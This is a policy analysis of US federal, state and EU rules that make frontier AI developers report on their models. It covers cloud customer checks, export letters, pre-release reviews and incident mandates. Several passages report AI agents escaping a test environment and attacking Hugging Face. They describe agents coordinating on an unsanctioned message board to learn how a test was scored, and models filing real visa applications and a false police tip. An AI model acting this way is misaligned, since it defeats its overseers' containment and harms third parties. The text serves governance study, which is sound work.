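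During an emergency, the President can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". Courts have read this phrase broadly. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order freezing an American charity's assets because of Hamas's interest in them, and rejected the charity's argument that only a legally enforceable interest counted.

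The President can also require "any person" to keep full records of these transactions and provide complete information about them under oath. Justia's *1996 US Code* (1996) already contained this wording, which covers information from before, during or after a transaction. The government can therefore ask an American cloud provider about a foreign customer's plans as well as its past use.

Penalties are much heavier under IEEPA than under section 705 of the DPA. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a cloud contract worth $100 million, the maximum would be $200 million. But IEEPA has no equivalent of section 705's criminal ban on leaking companies' answers, so a provider would have to rely mainly on the Trade Secrets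 Act and the exemptions from FOIA to protect its answers.

### The emergency behind the rule

President Obama declared an emergency in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. President Trump responded to the same emergency with Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. He explained in his *Text of a Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (White House, 2021) that the order addressed foreign hackers' use of American "infrastructure as a service", meaning computers and storage that customers rent over the internet. Hackers could rent a server, attack a target from it and move to another before investigators identified them.

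The 2023 AI order relied on the DPA for American developers and cluster owners. For foreign customers of cloud companies, President Biden invoked IEEPA and the 2015 emergency, as he told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). The link to that emergency was that a foreign attacker might train a large model to assist or automate cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not have fit the emergency well.

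### From a rental contract to a report

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who might be training large models.

If a foreign AI company wanted to rent 100,000 chips for a month, the provider would first collect the company's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, source of payment, and the internet addresses from which it used the account. The provider would collect this information from American customers too, to work out who is foreign. It would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it.

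The provider would then verify the identity of the foreign customer and any foreign owners. It could choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer and owners were. It would also need written procedures for when to refuse or close an account if verification failed. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

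A cloud provider would have to report a transaction with a foreign person if it knew the transaction could allow that person to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Verifying a customer would not by itself require a report. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, and a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts.

BIS planned to define these models by publishing technical conditions, which might include the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Until then, a customer had to exceed the 2023 order's thresholds for both training computation and cluster size, so the 96-day run on 30,000 chips would not have triggered a report.

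The provider's report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. BIS asked the public what else the report should include. Many foreign customers rent from a reseller abroad instead of directly from an American company. Those resellers would report to the American provider, which would pass the report to the Commerce Department. The provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days if it had evidence that the reseller was not identifying its customers.

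The duty applied to customers from friendly countries as well as adversaries. A French developer with no interest in cyberattacks could have triggered a report, because the test depended on what its model might be able to do.

### Costs and objections

BIS accepted that the rule would impose costs on at least some providers. Nearly all the work would have come from identifying ordinary customers, since few foreign companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations. BIS's definition of covered services included trial accounts and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users. The law firm Wilson Sonsini nevertheless expected the rule to cover a comparatively narrow set of providers (*First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*).

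Providers and others had raised their main objections in 2021, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on how to carry out Executive Order 13984. It received 21 replies. Most of those who discussed costs wanted the department to weigh them against the benefit to national security, and many feared the costs would be substantial. BIS responded by letting each provider design a program suited to its size and risks, and by dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers. It also planned to exempt providers that followed approved security practices, and expected to give companies a year to comply.

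These concessions would have helped, but providers normally asked new customers for little more than an email address and a payment method, and finding a company's beneficial owners takes more work. BIS could have avoided much of the cost by limiting the detailed checks to customers who rented thousands of chips, but those checks would then have missed the hackers who were the original reason for the rule.

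Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers can use false documents. This is a good objection for someone who rents one server for an afternoon, but a weaker one for a frontier developer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost about $139 million for 29 days. A customer spending that much will negotiate a contract, and the provider will want to know who is paying. The customer could still hide behind a respectable company, which is why the question about beneficial owners matters.

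Commenters also warned that customers might move to foreign cloud companies, mainly because of the order's "special measures", which would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners or customers in particular countries. BIS replied that the Secretary would consider the competitive harm before using them. This reply did not address the risk that customers might leave simply to avoid disclosure, though few foreign providers could supply 100,000 advanced chips.

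Industry commenters argued that the 2021 order did not cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries, and BIS agreed to exclude them from its definition of an American provider. A customer might therefore have avoided the rule by signing with a provider's subsidiary in another country. The rule would have covered such a contract only if BIS treated the subsidiary as a reseller.

The AI reports raised a further problem because, as Wilson Sonsini pointed out, the provider would be responsible for judging whether a customer might be training a covered model. A provider can count the chips it rents out, but it often cannot see what software runs on them, and it has no good way to tell whether a future model will be useful for cyberattacks. BIS's plan to set technical conditions was a reasonable answer, as long as the conditions depended on facts in the provider's records.

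### What happened to the rule

When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but kept his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984. In March 2026 he continued the national emergency behind that order for another year, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) still listed the order among the steps taken to address the emergency. BIS could therefore still require cloud providers to verify foreign customers. It does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the 2024 proposal, and no provider has had to file a report under it.

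In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder alternative, a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, the news agency IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reports might help with obvious cases, but they would not give officials a full count of foreign training runs, because a provider has little commercial reason to report a customer who pays on time.

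The government turned to export controls instead. BIS had advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in a third country.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, narrows that exception. Companies now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's parent company is based there. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get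 a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

The threshold is far lower than the one for AI training reports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip rated at 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. They would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations at 40 percent of their rated speed. The rule therefore restricts many customers who could not train a frontier model on the chips they rent but might use them to run one.

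A licensing rule like this can prevent some foreign use, but it doesn't show officials all of it. A data center that turns away Chinese customers has no reason to apply for a license, and a developer from an allied country can still rent chips without the government learning about it. BIS did add one reporting duty for exporters, who can send advanced chips to American-owned companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without a license but must report the shipments.

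BIS describes the new control as covering overseas data centers. It therefore appears to leave out foreign companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the 2024 proposal would have covered. The two also differ in legal basis, since export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and so do not depend on the President renewing a declaration of emergency every year.

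### Why the power fits American developers poorly

When an American company trains its own model in its own data center, there may be no foreign party involved. The government could look for a foreign interest elsewhere, such as in a shareholder, a chip or a customer. A foreign shareholder owns part of the company, not the model, and a factory in Taiwan normally has no interest in a chip once the buyer has paid for it. Sales to foreign customers are clearly foreign transactions, but questions about them would not naturally extend to a model that only the company's employees use.

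Even if a court accepted one of these links, the government would still have to connect its questions to a foreign threat. This would be easiest for questions about protecting model weights, which foreign spies may try to steal. It would be much harder for questions about a model escaping its developer's control or about automated AI research inside an American laboratory, because those risks can arise without foreign involvement.

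In its tariff ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court read IEEPA more narrowly than the President wanted. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" imports. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the Court distinguished that power from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

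This ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for the cloud proposal. The act expressly grants the power to demand records and reports but never mentions tariffs, and renting a computer to a foreigner is an ordinary transaction of the kind it covers. The Court did not have to decide how far "any interest" extends, but a judge who follows its approach would probably be skeptical if the government used a small foreign shareholding to justify questioning an American developer about all its training runs.

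BIS has continued to use IEEPA against network and cloud companies since the ruling. In its *Notice of Final Determination* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), published on December 1, it barred the network company RETN from providing internet connections, cloud computing and several related services to Americans starting January 1, 2027. The order shows that officials still consider the power usable in this field, but a court might disagree.

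### What suppliers and developers can each verify

A cloud provider's bills and contracts can help officials check what a developer tells them. The table is for cases where the developer rents its computers from a separate company.

| Fact | Computing supplier | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is paying | Can check payments and contracts | Knows its owners, but may hide them |
| Number of chips, location and dates | Can verify from its own records | Knows, but may misreport |
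| Computation used in training | Can calculate a maximum | Can calculate the actual total |
| Purpose of the work | Can sometimes infer it from patterns of use | Knows |
| Use of several suppliers | Sees only its own share | Can report the total |
| Protection of model weights | Can describe the data center's security | Can describe who has access |
| Red-team results and internal use | Usually knows nothing | Can report both |

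Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 29 days and reports a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. At their full rated speed, the chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. Officials could use the supplier's records to work out how large the run could have been, and would then have a reason to ask what the rest of the computing power was for. The records would not prove that the developer had lied, because chips never reach their full speed and some may have been serving customers.

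Officials would still have to combine reports from different suppliers. A developer could divide its work between two cloud companies, neither of which would see enough computation to file a report. The companies may also have reasons to protect a customer. Amazon and Google, for example, both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power.

Reports from cloud providers should take almost no time from a developer's researchers, because the providers' sales and compliance staff can prepare them from existing records. A customer might have to wait for an identity check before its first contract, but the 2024 proposal did not require government permission for a training run.

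This method works best for foreign developers that have no office or staff in the United States. BIS can't easily make such a company answer a survey, but it can question the American provider that rents it the chips. The method is least useful for a company like Google that trains models in its own data centers, because the supplier and the developer are the same company. To check its figures, officials would need records from a third party, such as the electricity utility or the chip manufacturer.

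## The 2026 model reviews and incident reporting demands

In 2026 the Trump administration asked frontier AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, instead of surveying the developers. In October, after a series of accidents, it also told them to report incidents immediately.

Officials first became alarmed about Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary review of models with such abilities.

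### How the voluntary review works

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies, including the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to design the review with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

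The NSA's director decides which models the review covers, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the review, however much computation went into it. A test of hacking skill can identify a small, capable model that the 2023 order's computation threshold would miss, but officials learn little from it about planned training runs.

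The order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners, though press reports and law firms have often described this as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on September 1 and to the public on September 22, the government could have access from August 2, 51 days before the public.

The order promises developers protection for confidentiality and intellectual property but leaves the details to the framework. Developers hand over their models voluntarily, so the secrecy rule in section 705 of the DPA would not apply. They would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act, Exemption 4 of FOIA and any agreement they reached with the agencies.

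The order also expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had restricted a new model by other means.

### The letters to Anthropic

BIS normally publishes its export controls, and they bind everyone who sells the product. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for particular exports. BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

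Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one to Anthropic on June 12, days after the company released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. HSF Kramer reported that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone.

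In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 before its release. Officials seem to have changed their minds because another American company warned that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. A survey probably would not have revealed the weakness, because the developer may not have known about it when it answered.

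The June 12 letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that fear, but considered it unprecedented to use these grounds against all foreign persons regardless of country. The firm also pointed to BIS's earlier advice that remote use of software is not an export. BIS did not narrow that advice in a published rule until November.

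Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive after losing access to Fable 5. The department lifted the controls within days of the lawsuit, so the court may have little left to decide.

Anthropic did not sue. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the June 12 letter did not meet that standard.

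Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that other departments had not conducted a review and that an is-informed letter did not require one. Members asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House, as *The Wall Street Journal* had reported. Kessler would not confirm the report but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he described as the job of a testing center elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

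Kessler's best argument is the need for speed. If attackers can get past the safeguards on a model that anyone can use, a few days of consultation between departments could allow more harm. But that supports acting first and reviewing the decision soon afterwards, which Congress could write into law. The need for speed does not justify also keeping the rules for the next developer private.

### How voluntary the review is

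Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The threat of an is-informed letter, which does not itself collect information, gives a developer a strong reason to volunteer it. Gina Raimondo had used the DPA in much the same way with chip companies in 2021.

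The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to HSF Kramer, and OpenAI seems to have complied. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 a developer, unnamed but evidently OpenAI, said it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

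The agencies had a draft framework ready by early August and invited leading developers to see it, but they still had not published it by mid-October. Adam Conner complained in *Lawfare* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

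That may overstate the government's legal power, since a developer can still release a model without permission. But a developer that skips the review risks a letter like the one Anthropic received even after offering a preview. Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and attackers could learn what officials fear most. Those reasons do not justify secrecy about deadlines, the choice of partners or a developer's right to contest a decision.

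### The October order to report incidents

On October 4, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

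They made their first demand five days later. Anthropic had told the government that, during tests, one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's real website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the practice form failed to load, so it found the real form (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

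The task force responded with a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. In it, the task force told SI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

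The statement applies to all AI companies, with no threshold based on computation or capability, and it does not define an incident, name a statute or set a penalty. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord that their chief executives signed in September. Trump has called that accord "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A court would be unlikely to enforce a moral obligation, and companies that didn't sign the accord have not taken on that obligation.

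The word "immediately" is also unclear, as Anthropic's two cases show.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic discovered it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

Anthropic was a week or two late at most if the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, and months late if it begins when the incident happens, though no company can report something it hasn't noticed. The Philadelphia police complained about the roughly two months it took to detect and report the tip, and most of that delay was in detection. A rule requiring prompt reporting would do little to shorten the delay unless it also required companies to monitor their models.

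The government could have given the demand a firmer legal basis by using section 705 or the Federal Trade Commission's power to order companies to file reports. Either route would probably have required it to define an incident and, for a demand on ten or more companies, to get approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. A company punished for ignoring the October statement could argue that the government had failed to get that approval.

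Using section 705 would also have protected the confidentiality of companies' reports. The task force instead told Anthropic to be fully open with "the entities involved and the public". Public disclosure helps victims and other developers, but companies have good reason to say less in public than in a confidential report.

### Turning the demand into a system

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter gave the task force 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It also put Michael in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents and commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers. Stan reported, citing a White House account, that members did not discuss new laws or rules.

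At about the same time, NIST, with the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The ninth is "Notify Government." The document also supplies the definition that the October 9 statement lacked. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if its primary cause was an attacker tricking the agent.

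The agencies separately defined a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near-misses are useful to an overseer because they are likely to be more common than serious accidents and reveal the same weaknesses. But they are easier to leave out of a report, since there may be no victim to complain.

The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well, because the Anthropic model was not under attack and it crossed from a practice task into a real government system. But the practices are voluntary, so the government does not require anyone to use this careful definition, even when responding to the vague demand that it calls mandatory.

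By the task force's meeting on November 12, nearly five weeks after the demand, Michael was still reporting progress on national standards for incident reports. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, describes advice to federal agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months if the companies report incidents. If that is right, the task force had somewhat softened its position since October, when it warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

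Companies have reason to worry about liability because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. Limited legal protection for the contents of a report, but not for the accident itself, would address much of this worry. An injured party could still sue, but would have to prove the case from other evidence.

### What a questionnaire would have shown before the Hugging Face break-in

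The most serious known incident of 2026 took place in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

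If the quarterly rule that BIS proposed in 2024 had been in force, OpenAI would have filed a notification on April 15, 2026, and its answers to BIS's questions would have been due around May 22. BIS could have asked how well OpenAI's models performed at hacking and how the company kept them contained during tests. Officials might have learned from the first answer that an escape would be dangerous. OpenAI believed that it isolated its agents, so it would probably have said so in its second answer.

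Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July it disclosed that its models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests, SiliconANGLE reported. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding had left them connected to it. Anthropic would presumably also have told BIS that the models had no internet access.

BIS could have asked better questions, such as when a company last tried to break out of its own test environment and what happened. The October practices would be a good source of such questions, since they include limiting communication between agents, restricting network access and testing controls before relying on them. If several developers had said they had never tested their isolation, officials could have warned the whole industry in the spring. A survey is better suited to finding missing precautions than to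 predicting a particular accident.

An incident report might have given a more specific warning. The Express Tribune also carried a story saying that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. If OpenAI noticed this at the time, an incident report in May could have alerted Hugging Face and led OpenAI to pause the tests. Under a quarterly system, a probe in late May would have come too late for the first set of answers, and the next notification was not due until July 15.

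But companies do not always notice breakouts. OpenAI and other developers disclosed several later ones weeks or months after they happened, and some only after independent researchers had found them. An overseer relying on developers' reports would therefore also need a way for victims and researchers to report incidents. The October practices recommend that companies provide one.

Even a prompt report from OpenAI would not have explained how hundreds of agents came to cooperate. Learning that required examining records of what the agents had done and written. The government could compel access to those records under section 705, but it would first need to know there was something to investigate.

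The break-in also shows why companies may hesitate to be candid. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI over it in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Reviews and surveys compared

A review gives officials much better evidence about a model's abilities than a survey does. Government testers can use methods the developer did not think of, and they don't have to trust the developer's account of the results. Reviews also have a clearer link to decisions. If Kessler's account is right, a government evaluation led directly to the June 12 letter, whereas officials have publicly linked the 2024 survey only to a proposal for more surveys.

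The June order's review covers one danger in one model at a time. It was not designed to reveal where a company's computing clusters are, how the company protects its model weights or what it does with unreleased models. The review also comes too late for some accidents. The Anthropic model that filed visa applications did so during testing, so a check just before release would have found the problem only after the harm.

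Reviews are more likely than surveys to delay a release, because a survey imposes no comparable wait. Thirty days is almost a third of the length of the 96-day training run in the earlier example, although a developer could lose little time by doing its own final tests during the review. The 18 days without Fable 5 were more obviously disruptive because customers were already using it. Whether surveys or reviews slow development overall is a larger question.

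Surveys are also more predictable. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer could have calculated whether it had to report and looked up the deadline. Under the June order, it has to ask the NSA whether a classified test covers its model, and it may have only a draft of the framework to plan from. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

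Private decisions also leave more room for favoritism. Officials help choose which companies receive a powerful model first, and early access could be worth a lot to a bank or security firm whose rivals have to wait. Officials can also restrict one developer's model and leave a similar one alone. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain label when the June 12 letter arrived. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the letter, but without published criteria, the company's customers and competitors cannot rule that out.

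The testers' independence matters for the same reason. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reports that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Close contact could help the White House respond faster to a dangerous result, but it could also make it easier for political staff to influence which models the center examines or how it describes them.

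BIS could show favoritism in a survey too, by choosing who receives it or by pursuing one company's incomplete answers harder than another's. But unequal treatment is easier to spot when every developer gets the same questions, and the worst a company faces at that stage is more paperwork.

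## Reporting required by statute in US states and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to report on their models. Unlike the White House task force's demand of October 2026, these laws set out in advance who must report, to whom and by when. The California and EU laws already apply, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

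### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point BIS left unclear in its 2024 proposal.

Most of the law's duties, and all of its fines, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Revenue is a poor guide to danger because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Such a company would have to report incidents, but not publish a safety framework or tell the state about internal use.

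A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it judges and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and manages its own use of its models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

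When or before it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries cover a subject that outsiders can barely observe, but the company decides what to assess and how to summarize it, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to ask follow-up questions. The law also doesn't require companies to report planned training runs or computing clusters, so officials can't use it to prepare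 for a new model.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers and members of the public can both report incidents through the Cal OES portal.

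The public can't obtain companies' incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state may send them to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries on internal use, so it is unclear whether a federal overseer could see those summaries.

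The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to those who use it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

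These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects employees who report violations, so it may not cover someone who reports a dangerous but legal experiment.

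### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The difference may be smaller than it looks. California's 15 days run from discovery, but Hochul said New York's 72 hours would run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*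 (2025). A New York developer that investigated for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could therefore report later than California would allow.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules, so it may be able to fix problems like this without waiting for the legislature. Large developers must also file a statement of their identity and ownership before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Officials can learn from the statement whom to question, but not when the next training run will start.

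MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that negotiators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection from New York's final AI safety law. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois restored both provisions that New York dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. It resembles the other two laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own framework, a failure that officials reading a summary would probably miss. The law takes effect in January 2027, when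 its state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin. The framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The incident that California's law missed

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six months. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

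- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The attack injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category fits best, since the agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. That category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Using an unapproved message board is not necessarily deception, though, and someone would also have had to show that it raised the chance of a disaster as large as the law specifies. The developer is the first to judge this, when it decides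 whether to file a report.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. This definition would have fit the Hugging Face attack much better. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one.

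A broader definition would produce more reports, but probably not an unmanageable number. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and an agency could read that many short reports. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

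### The first filings and what California did next

California's portal does not show how many reports it has received. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of incidents, with companies' names removed. For now, outsiders can judge only the documents that developers publish.

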